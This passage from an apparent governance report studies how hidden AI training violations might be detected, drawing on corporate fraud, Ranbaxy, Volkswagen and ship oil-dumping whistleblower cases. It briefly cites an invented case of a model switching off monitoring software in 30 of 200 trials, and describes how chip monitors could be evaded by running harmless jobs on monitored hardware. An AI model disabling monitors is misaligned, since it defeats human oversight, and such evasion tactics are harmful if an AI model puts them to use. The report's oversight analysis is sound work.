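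The 33% estimate assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud. That is almost certainly false, and any missed frauds would make the normal detection rate lower. If the new auditors and everyone else found only 80% of the frauds, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 26%. The paper therefore calls its estimate an upper bound.

The assumption that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies matters more, because if it is wrong, the normal detection rate could be higher. If Andersen's clients had been one and a half times as likely to commit fraud, the rate would be about 50%. Fairly good evidence suggests they were not. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse than other companies, and from 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had passed, the two groups had similar rates of exposed misconduct.

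The estimate for auditor-detected fraud is less reliable because it depends on only 21 cases. Leaving out communication and transport companies raises it from 0.29 to 0.59 but hardly changes the figure for corrected accounts. An earlier draft of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put the headline detection rate at a quarter. The 2023 paper also cites Zakolyukina, whose model of how chief executives manipulate accounts implies a rate of 6%. A fair reading is that about a third of fraud is detected, and quite possibly less.

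Together, the two studies allow a rough estimate of the chance that an employee exposes a given fraud. Of the 216 known frauds, including those that companies revealed themselves, employees exposed 26, or 12%. If only a third of frauds become known, employees expose about 12% × 0.33, or 4%, of all frauds. The confidence interval for the detection rate gives a range of 3% to 5%. The studies define fraud somewhat differently, and counting secret tips to journalists would raise the estimate, but it is still far below one in six.

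For most hidden training violations, insiders are the only practical source today, so they should account for nearly all of the violations that come to light, but those could still be few. If employees had been the only detectors in the finance record, their share of the exposed frauds would have risen to 100%, while the chance of a fraud being exposed would have dropped from about 33% towards 4%. It would probably have stayed above 4%, since employees might eventually have reported some of the frauds that others exposed first.

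### What finance has that AI lacks

American law requires listed companies to have an outside auditor check their accounts every year. Auditing of AI companies is less established. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products. When assessors see private information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Illinois will require audits, but not until 2028.

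Audits alone are not enough, because auditors also have reasons to keep quiet. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% when somebody else exposed it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put independent directors, not managers, in charge of hiring and firing auditors, and it required closer checks on companies' internal controls. Auditors' share of detections then rose from 6% to 24%. Several other reforms happened at about the same time, so it is impossible to say which one caused the increase. Still, the increase suggests that outside reviewers of AI companies might report more if the people they review could not dismiss them.

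Short sellers are no more likely to uncover hidden training runs. An investor who suspected Google or Meta of one could short the company's shares, but would profit only if the price fell when the news came out. California's $1 million penalty would be tiny for companies of that size, and some investors might be pleased to hear about a powerful new model. The EU's fines, which can rise with turnover, would be a better reason to bet, but the investor would still need evidence that the run had happened.

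Financial fraud also tends to come out eventually, because a company can't pay its bills with profits that exist only on paper. Most of the 64 cases that companies revealed themselves followed a change of management or a financial crisis. A model from an undeclared training run works just as well as one from a declared run, so it can earn real money for years without causing a crisis that forces the company to admit where the model came from.

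## Who discovers falsified data in drug and vehicle-emissions filings?

Journalists and short sellers can at least study a company's published accounts. A falsified AI filing would be more like a false drug application or emissions certificate, where the company tests its own product and submits the results, and the regulator cannot easily repeat the tests. A former employee of the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy exposed a fraud of this kind by telling the authorities that the company was inventing test data. At Volkswagen, engineers knew for years that the company's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, but university researchers with no inside information exposed the cheating.

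### The report inside Ranbaxy

To sell a generic copy of a brand-name drug in the United States, a company has to supply the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with data showing that the copy reaches the bloodstream much as the original does and stays stable until its expiry date. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a *Fortune* investigation based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, quotes a former head of the FDA's generic drugs office as saying that the system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant".

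The Ranbaxy case began in 2004, when the World Health Organization inspected Vimta Laboratories, a contractor that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs, and found identical results for different patients. Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, then asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed research information, to check all the company's drugs. Thakur's team compared the manufacturing data with what Ranbaxy had told regulators, and within ten days had enough for a first report to the chief executive. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had brought to market in Brazil since 2000.

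Late that year, Kumar told a committee of the board that the company had fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and informing regulators. No one in the room spoke, and he resigned within two days. Ranbaxy withdrew the seven AIDS drugs that Vimta had tested from the WHO's approved list and kept quiet about the rest.

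Thakur stayed on without his protector. Internal auditors spent ten weeks in his department, and the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says its IT staff planted the evidence. He resigned in April 2005. Much of this story comes from Thakur, and an official who spoke to him at the time disputes part of it. But Ranbaxy's later guilty plea confirms that it lied to the FDA.

### From the first email to the settlement

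In August 2005, Thakur wrote to American, British and Brazilian regulators and the WHO under a false name, posing as a company scientist. Nobody replied. Eban judges that the message lacked the detail and authority to get attention. Thakur then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official arranged a call. In October, the official's division asked for urgent inspections.

FDA inspectors spent five days at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory in February 2006. The factory had passed their previous inspection, in December 2004. This time they found that staff routinely threw away raw data, and that the climate-controlled chambers for testing how drugs age were full of stray samples with no logbooks. They also took samples of Sotret, an acne drug, which turned out to degrade long before its expiry date.

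An inspector could miss Ranbaxy's false stability data because the numbers can look normal in a filing. A stability test measures a drug repeatedly, for example after three, six and nine months. According to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), Ranbaxy admitted running some of these tests late or on the same day, and keeping samples in a refrigerator. To find the problem, an inspector would have to compare the reported dates with the laboratory's own records, which Ranbaxy did not always keep. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* adds that the company backdated tests and submitted data for which no test samples existed.

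The FDA also inspected foreign factories less strictly than American ones. Inspections of American plants could come without notice and last up to six weeks, while those abroad could come with weeks of warning and last less than a week. Even in 2006, the FDA gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. Thakur heard from former colleagues that senior managers were staying at the factories and producing the documents inspectors might request. He had already warned the FDA that staff fabricated papers overnight, so the request for the inspections recommended that inspectors collect documents the same day they asked for them.

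The difference between the 2004 and 2006 visits is good evidence that Thakur's information mattered, but other things had changed too. The Vimta affair had made several regulators suspicious, and Ranbaxy had decided to move its production for the American market to Paonta Sahib.

Progress after the inspection was slow. The FDA stopped considering new applications from the factory in 2006, and armed agents searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters in February 2007. The FDA did not block imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs until September 2008, and it had approved 11 of them after Thakur first made contact.

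In May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's first email, Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies, but prosecutors charged none of its executives. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) divides the $500 million into $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims. IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million* reports that Thakur, who had filed a qui tam suit in 2007, received about $48.6 million.

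### What Volkswagen's engineers knew

Carmakers need certificates from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) before they can sell a new model. In the standard emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognized the pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on during the test. It turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases.

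The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* gives the best account of what employees knew, in a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true. In May 2006, an engineer warned colleagues by email that a version of the software borrowed from Audi existed only to beat the test and that they could "absolutely not" use it in the American project. That autumn, junior engineers objected, with their supervisors' support. In November, the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand heard their objections, decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

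In 2012, cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode for too long. They told two senior supervisors, who each instructed them to destroy the document they had used to explain the problem. Some employees raised concerns again when colleagues proposed improving the software so that it would detect a test by checking whether the steering wheel was turning, since the wheel stays still when a car is tested on rollers. A supervisor approved the change in April 2013. All these objections stayed inside the company, and no employee explained the software to American regulators until August 2015, more than nine years after the first warning.

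### A $69,000 road test

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to know how much European diesel cars sold in the United States polluted in ordinary driving. The West Virginia University engineers who did the work date the first contact to November 2012 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). They proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000.

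Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable equipment that measured exhaust while the cars were on the road, and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes in California and a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested in CARB's laboratory.

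On the road, two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times and 5 to 20 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The vital clue was that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory. The EPA's routine checks of cars already in use had shown no problem, presumably because the software could recognize those standard tests too. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the WVU team, says that "serendipity played a major role".

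The measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. CARB tested the cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. The company formed a task force to answer them. For about 18 months, its staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered repairs that would not solve the problem.

Then the regulators threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that kept the cheating hidden. An employee at the meeting ignored the script and explained that the cars treated their exhaust differently in tests and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. The employee was closer to a witness than a whistleblower, since the regulators were already asking, but gave CARB an explanation it could not get from its measurements.

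Other insiders destroyed evidence. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents after an in-house lawyer hinted that they should check their files before a preservation order took effect. The company later recovered many of the documents.

In March 2015, Audi employees told CARB that the larger 3-liter engines did not have the same problem. CARB accepted this answer and approved the new models the next day. These engines also had cheating software, but the EPA did not publicly accuse the company over them until November.

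Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with the software in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The $4.3 billion it agreed to pay was on top of $15.7 billion in settlements for the cars and the environmental damage.

### How many fraud cases begin with a qui tam suit?

Two cases are too few to show which route is more common. Cases under the False Claims Act, the law behind qui tam suits, provide a much larger record, though the Act covers false claims for money and not every false statement to a regulator. The table uses the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, which cover October 1986 to September 2025. "New matters" are new investigations, referrals and suits. The health rows cover cases in which the Department of Health and Human Services is the main agency affected, so they include hospitals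 and insurers as well as drugmakers.

| Cases | New matters that were qui tam suits | Money recovered through qui tam suits |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1986–2025 | 18,253 of 25,826 (71%) | $61.0bn of $85.7bn (71%) |
| All, fiscal year 2025 | 1,297 of 1,698 (76%) | $5.3bn of $6.9bn (78%) |
| Health, 1986–2025 | 10,487 of 12,326 (85%) | $46.7bn of $60.0bn (78%) |
| Health, fiscal year 2025 | 458 of 641 (71%) | $4.5bn of $5.7bn (79%) |
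| Defense, 1986–2025 | 1,883 of 3,415 (55%) | $4.8bn of $7.7bn (62%) |

The dollar total of False Claims Act settlements and judgments and the number of new qui tam suits both set records in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The dollar total includes judgments of $1.6 billion against Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. Both are under appeal, so the government may not collect all of the money. Without them, the qui tam share of the dollar total falls from 78% to about 69%.

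The older figures also leave out some recoveries that local federal prosecutors made without a whistleblower's suit. The Justice Department began counting these in October 2019, and qui tam cases account for 69% of all the money recovered since then, so the omission probably doesn't change the qui tam share much.

These shares are far higher than the 17% of corporate frauds that employees exposed in the study by Dyck and colleagues, partly because the two sources count different things. A person who brings a qui tam suit need not be an insider, and many suits fail. More importantly, the statistics come from a system that Congress designed around private lawsuits with large rewards. Such a system can get most of its cases from private people, but this doesn't mean that insiders would supply most cases under a law without rewards.

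Even within this system, cases over falsified test data are unusual. *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that, unlike the Ranbaxy case, earlier cases against drugmakers came mainly from off-label marketing, or promoting a drug for uses the FDA has not approved.

There are probably two reasons for this. First, off-label marketing leads fairly directly to a bill, because a sales representative promotes the unapproved use, a doctor prescribes the drug and a government health program pays. Second, it is hard to hide from sales representatives, who receive the instructions and can keep the emails and slides. Fabricated stability data might be known only to people in one laboratory, possibly abroad, and a lawyer has to work harder to connect it to a particular payment. A falsified AI test result would be more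 like fabricated stability data than off-label marketing.

### Test results for unreleased models

The West Virginia team could check Volkswagen's claims because anyone can get a car and drive it. Ranbaxy's pills were on sale too, but testing them could not reveal most of the fraud, because much of the company's lying was about past laboratory work. A pill can pass a test today even if the company invented the results it filed three years ago. The FDA tested close to 100 samples of Ranbaxy's drugs, and its commissioner defended leaving the drugs on the market by saying the samples met their specifications. Eban notes that this was not quite true, since Sotret had failed.

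More than a few people knew each secret. Thakur describes the practices at Ranbaxy as common knowledge among senior managers, and Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with several levels of management. The number of people who knew at Volkswagen is less certain, because some of the 40 who deleted files may have learned of the software only in 2015. But many people can clearly know about a violation without any of them reporting it promptly.

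Thakur received a large reward, but it can't explain why he came forward, because he didn't learn that he could sue until 2007, about 19 months after his first email. The reward may help explain how he kept going, since the suit gave him a lawyer when he was worried about his own legal position. Volkswagen's engineers had no obvious way to get a similar reward, because private drivers, not the government, bought most of the cars. Some had also helped build the software and would have been reporting themselves. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of a reward from that of guilt, loyalty or fear.

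A test result for an unreleased AI model combines the difficulties of checking drug data and vehicle-emissions data. In the invented example, a company found its model switching off monitoring software in 30 of 200 trials and deleted those trials from its summary. Outsiders can run similar trials only if the company releases the model, and by then it may have trained the model further. Whatever their results, these later trials would not show how the earlier version behaved or prove that anyone had falsified the summary. To determine that, a regulator would need the original records and the exact version the company tested. If companies had to keep a copy of each tested version, a regulator could repeat the test years later.

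The EU's AI Office can now evaluate models itself, which could put it in something like CARB's position. It would have to know that the model existed, get the right version, and have tests that the company had not seen. Volkswagen's software worked because the test pattern was public, and a developer could likewise train a model to do well on published safety tests. After the scandal, the EPA announced that it might use additional tests to look for cheating, and its settlement requires Volkswagen to test cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating.

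CARB could also refuse to certify the following year's cars, which gave Volkswagen a strong reason to stop stalling. California's AI law doesn't require developers to get state approval, so the state can't apply the same pressure by withholding it. An official who suspected a false test summary would have to build a case from internal records. An insider could tell the official which version of the model to ask for, where the original results were and who had changed them.

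## How does paying crew members expose secret pollution at sea?

American courts can pay sailors who report that their ship has secretly dumped oil. Of the offenses that insiders are paid to report, this one is probably the most similar to a hidden training violation, because usually only the crew sees the dumping and the ship's officers falsify a log to cover it up. Reports from crew members seem to have led to more than half of the prosecutions. By comparison, employees exposed 17% of the corporate frauds studied by Dyck and colleagues.

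### Why prosecutors charge the log

Water mixed with oil from the engines collects in the bilge, the lowest part of a ship's hull. MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, lets a ship pump this water overboard only if it contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million. The crew cleans the water with a machine called an oily water separator, and a sensor stops the discharge if too much oil is left. The crew can also keep the waste on board and pay to unload it in port. They must enter each transfer or disposal in an oil record book.

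Because dumping waste at sea avoids the expense of unloading it in port, some crews attach a "magic pipe", a removable pipe or hose that carries the waste around the separator and into the sea. They hide it before inspectors come aboard. *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges* (Schuler, 2026) describes two other methods, both used on the container ship *MSC Samira III*. The crew first pumped oily water out through the sewage system. Later they ran fresh water past the working sensor while the oily water went overboard.

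The United States has no jurisdiction over a foreign ship that dumps oil in international waters, as the Center for Public Integrity explains. But when the ship reaches an American port, its officers have to show the Coast Guard the oil record book, and if they knowingly present a false one, they commit a crime in the United States. Prosecutors therefore usually charge the company for the false log. They still have to prove that the dumping happened, since otherwise the log might be accurate, but they don't have to show where the oil went or what harm it did.

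They use the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which Congress passed in 1980 to put MARPOL into effect. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations*, a knowing violation is a felony, and the authorities can seize the ship to pay the fine or stop it from leaving port until the owner posts a bond. In 1987 Congress added the reward, which allows a court to pay up to half of the fine to "the person giving information leading to conviction".

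The Act adds little to that sentence. The person need not be American or the first to report, and judges get no criteria for choosing an amount between zero and half. The Act doesn't mention sailors who took part in the dumping or waited a long time to report it. Unlike someone who brings a qui tam suit, the sailor doesn't have to sue anybody. Officials can also pay out half of a civil penalty, but these penalties are at most $25,000 per violation per day, so the large rewards come from criminal fines.

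### How often a crew member is the source

The Justice Department acknowledges that it depends on crews. *Maritime Whistleblowers* (Kohn, 2019) quotes the department telling a court that violations are "extremely difficult to uncover" unless crew members with firsthand knowledge come forward. *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (Whistleblower Network News, 2018) describes another case, in which prosecutors wrote that without the whistleblowers the dumping "likely would not have been discovered". Prosecutors make some of these statements while asking a judge to approve a reward, so they have a reason to stress how useful the sailor was. Their statements are still plausible, because much of the dumping happens at night and far from land, and a ship may stay in port for only a day or two.

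Good numbers are harder to find. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) cites a Justice Department figure that over 50% of prosecutions over oily water separators involved whistleblowers. The article argues for tighter limits on rewards, so exaggerating their effect would not obviously have helped its case. *Reliance on whistleblowers weighs on US vessel pollution cases* (Raanan, 2022) reports that the Coast Guard would not speculate on how many investigations begin with a whistleblower.

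A higher figure, 76%, is widely repeated. Transparency International's *Merchant Sailors expose Fraudulent Bilge Dumping* gives it as the share of cases since 1993 that a whistleblower raised. The figure comes from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington law firm that represents whistleblowers. In May 2018, the firm published a review of 100 prosecutions from 1993 to 2017 that it had found in PACER, the federal courts' online records. In those cases, the government obtained more than $270 million in sanctions and paid 206 whistleblowers more than $33 million, an average of about $164,000 each. Stephen Kohn, a partner in the firm, also chaired the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that published a further breakdown of the 100 cases two months later.

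The breakdown suggests that the 76% doesn't measure quite what people think it does. Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblowers are Crucial to Combating Ocean Pollution* (2018) sorts the 76 cases by who was president when the court granted the reward, with 30 under Republicans and 46 under Democrats. All 76 cases therefore seem to have ended in a reward. But courts can also reward crew members who helped after an inspector had already become suspicious, so the count may include cases that no tip started. It would also miss any case that a sailor started without being paid.

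The 100 cases are also not a random sample. Raanan reports that the Justice Department had collected more than $750 million in vessel pollution cases since 1989, nearly three times the total in the firm's sample, although over a longer period. Crew members probably start more than half of the prosecutions, and perhaps as many as three quarters.

As with financial fraud, whistleblowers can account for a large share of the known cases even if any given violation is unlikely to come to light. John Cruden, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Center for Public Integrity that prosecutors were probably seeing only "part of the iceberg". The threat of exposure also doesn't stop every company. Overseas Shipholding Group, a tanker company, kept breaking the law on some ships during the three years it was under investigation. Unix Line pleaded guilty in 2003 and again later over similar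 conduct, according to gCaptain's *Recent APPS Case Shows Importance of Whistleblowers*.

### What the courts have paid

Crew members received rewards in all five cases in the table. By law, a reward can be at most half of the fine under the Act, but some of these penalties also cover other crimes, so the last column can understate how generous the court was.

| Company | Year of reward | Total penalty | Reward | Share of penalty |
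|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas Shipholding Group | 2007 | $37 million | $5.25 million among 12 people | 14% |
| Polembros Shipping | 2009 | $2.7 million fine, plus a $100,000 payment | $540,000 among 9 people | 19% |
| Irika Shipping | 2010 | $4 million | $500,000 among 4 people | 13% |
| Princess Cruise Lines | 2017 | $40 million | $1 million to 1 person | 2.5% |
| Misuga Kaiun | 2020 | $1.5 million | $375,000 to 1 person | 25% |

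The Princess case led to the largest penalty ever for deliberate pollution from ships. In August 2013, a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* found that colleagues had used a magic pipe to dump about 4,200 gallons of oily waste off the coast of England. He quit when the ship reached Southampton and went to the British authorities, who passed his evidence to the US Coast Guard. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution* (2016) reports that the evidence included pictures taken before and after the pipe disappeared. Senior engineers had removed it and ordered the crew to lie. The chief engineer held a sham meeting to look into the allegations and held up a sign warning the others that headquarters in Los Angeles might be listening.

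When American inspectors boarded the ship in New York that September, some of the crew were still lying. The investigation eventually uncovered illegal practices on five ships. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping* reports that Princess agreed to plead guilty in December 2016, and that in April 2017 the judge sentenced the company and awarded $1 million to the engineer, who had waited more than three and a half years.

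The *Caribbean Princess* had been dumping waste since 2005 and called regularly at American ports. The reward was available the whole time, but the investigation began only after the new engineer reported the dumping in 2013. A large possible reward evidently does not guarantee a quick report, even when a series of engineers must have known.

The case of Misuga Kaiun, the operator of the *Diamond Queen*, is more ordinary and shows how a judge sets the amount. A crew member, Emmanuel Nestal, gave the Coast Guard photographs and videos of altered equipment in the engine room and pointed out a valve where inspectors don't normally look. He also handed over a sounding log, the engineers' record of how full each tank is, which the chief engineer had falsified to match the oil record book. Other crew members confirmed Nestal's account.

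The government asked the court to give Nestal the maximum reward, $750,000. In *United States of America vs. Misuga Kaiun Co. LTD* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2020), the judge agreed with the purpose of rewards but called this amount excessive and awarded half of it. Nestal had taken part in at least one of the discharges, his cooperation had not taken long, and about three other crew members had also helped, though only after the Coast Guard approached them. The company had promised not to retaliate. The judge wanted to avoid a "windfall" and noted that no single person had received more than $350,000 in the earlier cases the government cited.

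Some of this reasoning is open to question. The list of earlier cases was incomplete. The Princess engineer had received $1 million three years before, and Kohn reports an individual award of $2.1 million in a case against OMI Corporation. Misuga's promise could not stop other shipping companies from refusing to hire Nestal. In 2009, a lawyer for four crew members in another case told the court that they could no longer find work at sea because they had reported pollution. If judges reduce rewards for people who took part in the pollution, many of the people with the best evidence will receive less. On the *MSC Samira III*, for example, senior officers made junior crew members move the waste.

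In the Eagle Ship Management case, the discharge itself took place in American waters. On 14 March 2021, a crew member of the *Gannet Bulker*, which was anchored near the mouth of the Mississippi, sent a message on social media saying that the engine room had flooded and that the crew had pumped the oily water overboard at night. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Waste into U.S. Waters* (2025), senior officers lied to the Coast Guard, destroyed a computer printout, and wrote false, backdated personnel evaluations to discredit the whistleblower, whose identity they knew.

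A court sentenced the chief engineer to a year and a day in prison in 2022. The company received a $1.75 million fine and four years of probation on 16 October 2025, more than four and a half years after the message (U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al*). The Justice Department's announcements don't mention a reward.

Inspectors may also have found one recent case without a tip. The *MSC Samira III* called at Philadelphia twice in January 2025, 18 days apart. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case* (2026) reports that inspectors found oil in the engine room and maintenance problems on the first visit, but that the Coast Guard discovered the illegal discharges only on the second. MSC Shipmanagement and the ship's owner pleaded guilty, and their combined fine of $1.75 million was announced in September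 2026. Published accounts credit the inspections and don't mention a whistleblower, though prosecutors do not always reveal one.

In November 2026, CBS News' *Coast Guard launches criminal investigation into MSC Poesia cruise ship* (2026) reported another possible magic pipe case, in Miami. Prosecutors had not charged anyone by mid-November, and it is unclear what led the Coast Guard to investigate.

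### Waiting for an American port

Shipowners object that rewards make sailors slower to report. They say a crew member who sees illegal dumping should tell the company at once so that the company can stop it. Instead, some sailors collect photographs for months and hand them to the Coast Guard when the ship reaches the United States, while the pollution continues. Michael Chalos, a lawyer for shipping companies, told the Center for Public Integrity that owners spend a lot on compliance programs but "can't outbid the government".

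Maritime Professional describes several disputes of this kind. In a Texas case, a sailor signed a company declaration that he knew of no violations, and a few days later gave the Coast Guard a memorandum with hundreds of photographs. The government requested $500,000 for him, the company objected, and the court awarded $200,000. In a Maryland case, the operator complained that the whistleblower had never raised the problem, although the ship had visited 16 ports in eight months and had received four visits from company superintendents and two outside inspections. The ship's owner did not object to the part of the reward that came from its own fine, and the court set that part at $462,500.

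The objection has some force, because a reward that is a share of the fine may encourage sailors to wait for evidence of more discharges, which can support a larger fine. But sailors also have good reasons to wait that have nothing to do with money. A sailor who reports on board has to go on living and working with the people he has accused, hundreds of miles from the nearest police officer. One Overseas Shipholding engineer had accused the company of wrongdoing and was already on his way back to the Philippines when a hotel night clerk helped him reach the Coast Guard. The Justice Department has defended rewards in court as compensation for the risk, citing "the realities of life at sea".

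An early report can also prompt offenders to destroy the evidence. The engineers on the *Caribbean Princess* took down the pipe once they suspected that someone had talked, and without the earlier photographs it would have been a new employee's word against his superiors'. Reporting in another country may also achieve little. The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Investigates Possible "Magic Pipe" Case on MSC Poesia* (2026) notes that authorities abroad rarely treat untreated discharges as a crime. The *Caribbean Princess* engineer went to the British, and this worked mainly because they passed his evidence on to the Americans.

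Reporting pollution to the company sometimes works, but only partly. A junior crew member on the tanker *Swift Winchester* told a superintendent at V.Ships Norway, the ship's manager, that a hose was discharging oily waste through the sewage tank. The superintendent investigated, and the company dismissed the chief engineer. In August 2022, however, his replacement had the crew clean an oily filter on deck, and the waste washed into the sea. Nobody corrected the oil record book, which was still false when the ship later entered two American ports. A crew member gave the Coast Guard photographs and video. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense* (2025) reports the $2 million fine that followed.

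Judges could deal with the worst delays without requiring sailors to go to their bosses first. Maritime Professional suggests that courts ask how long the whistleblower waited and whether the delay was justified, and the Misuga judge did consider timing. The threat of a tip may also make companies act sooner. Some owners responded by encouraging crews to report internally, then corrected the record book and notified the country where the ship is registered before the Coast Guard got involved.

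Delay could matter more for AI. Eight months is about two and a half times as long as the 96-day training run in the earlier example, so an engineer who spent that long gathering evidence would report the violation only after the model had been trained.

### What carries over to AI

At an AI company, as in a ship's engine room, very few people may know about a particular violation. For example, only a manager and two testers might know that someone deleted 30 failed trials from a safety summary. The violation also leaves a false record that other records may contradict. On the *Diamond Queen*, the tank measurements should have agreed with the oil record book, so the chief engineer had to fake both. Similarly, a developer that understates its compute has to falsify its chip bookings to match.

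A version of the fresh-water trick could also defeat the proposed devices that would monitor AI chips. Even a tamper-proof sensor can mislead inspectors if the company controls what passes through it. A developer might, for example, run a harmless job on the monitored chips and do the real training on unmonitored chips elsewhere in the building. On ships, it often takes a crew member to explain that the sensor was accurately measuring fresh water instead of the ship's waste water.

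Photographs would be less convincing in an AI case. A picture of a hose bypassing a separator needs little explanation, but the AI equivalent might be a screenshot of test results or a copy of a training log, which is easier to fake and takes an expert to interpret. Officials would have to compare it with the company's own systems before anyone changed those systems.

AI regulators would also need a way to get inside companies. After a tip, Coast Guard officers can board the ship, search for the pipe, examine the record book and interview the crew while the ship is held in port, so they can find out fairly quickly whether the tip is true. Inspections also give sailors a chance to slip a note to an official. AI companies have no equivalent of a port call, and their engineers don't meet inspectors from the EU's AI Office at work.

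A cargo ship also has to dock to earn money, and when it enters a US port, the United States can punish lies about pollution that happened on the other side of the world. The EU has similar leverage over a company that trains a model abroad and wants to sell it in Europe, but much less over one that keeps the model for its own research.

The money would also be a weaker incentive for AI engineers. For a sailor who earns $1,500 a month, the average reward of $164,000 is about nine years' pay. For an AI engineer who earns $500,000 a year, it is about four months' pay. Even half of California's maximum penalty would be $500,000, or one year's salary for that engineer, who might also risk losing company shares worth far more.

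Sailors often work on a ship for a few months and then move on. The Princess engineer was newly hired, and he left the ship before he reported. Reporting can still end a career at sea, as the four crew members found in 2009. But a sailor on a short contract has less to lose with any one employer than an AI engineer who has spent years at a company and holds unvested shares.

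## How many people would know of a secret training run, and would one report it?

Far more people work on a large training run than in a ship's engine room, so a hidden run should have more potential whistleblowers than a "magic pipe", which ships use to dump oily waste illegally. But someone can work on a run for months without knowing that it is illegal. And even if hundreds of colleagues do know, they may all keep quiet for the same reasons.

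### Seeing the run and knowing that it is illegal

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the developers' papers on three models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI listed 287 people for GPT-4 (85 of them "core" contributors), Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 (222 core), and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini (712 core). The companies used different definitions, and the lists probably leave out many people with some knowledge of the work, such as data center maintenance staff. Microsoft supplied the infrastructure for GPT-4, but its staff do not seem to be on OpenAI's list. But a company hiding a training run would presumably use a smaller team.

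Most of these people see only part of a run. The table uses as its example the invented company in Lyon, which does not notify the European Commission of a run above 10^25 FLOP.

| Group | What they normally see | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | The size of the model, its data and the planned compute | Whether the company has notified the Commission |
| Infrastructure staff | How many chips the job uses, and for how long | What the job is for |
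| Data suppliers | A large order for data | Whether the run took place, and how big it was |
| Data center operators | Busy chips and high power use | Which model is in training, if any |
| Finance staff | The bill for chips and electricity | How many FLOP the money bought |
| Lawyers | The legal duties and the company's filings | The true compute total, if the engineers' managers hide it |
| Testers | How the model behaves | How much compute it took |
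| Senior executives | Most of the above | Little, if they ordered the violation |

To recognize this violation, a person has to know how big the run is, that the law requires notice of a run that big, and that the company has not given that notice. The engineers know the size, while the lawyers know the law and what the company has filed. If a director assures the engineers that the lawyers have dealt with the Commission, 200 people might see the run while only ten know that it is illegal.

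The number also depends on the type of violation, and Baker and colleagues list who would know about each. A secret data center would involve builders, security guards, chip and power suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff. An undeclared run in a known data center could involve only the researchers, the people who order it, the staff who manage the computers, and anyone who has to alter a legitimate project to hide it. Satellites cannot detect the second method, which also has fewer witnesses.

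A falsified test summary might have only three witnesses, a manager and two testers, while a skipped safeguard could have thousands. In the earlier example, 3,000 engineers got a model before the outside testers did. Any of them could have compared the dates with the company's published framework, though probably few would have thought to.

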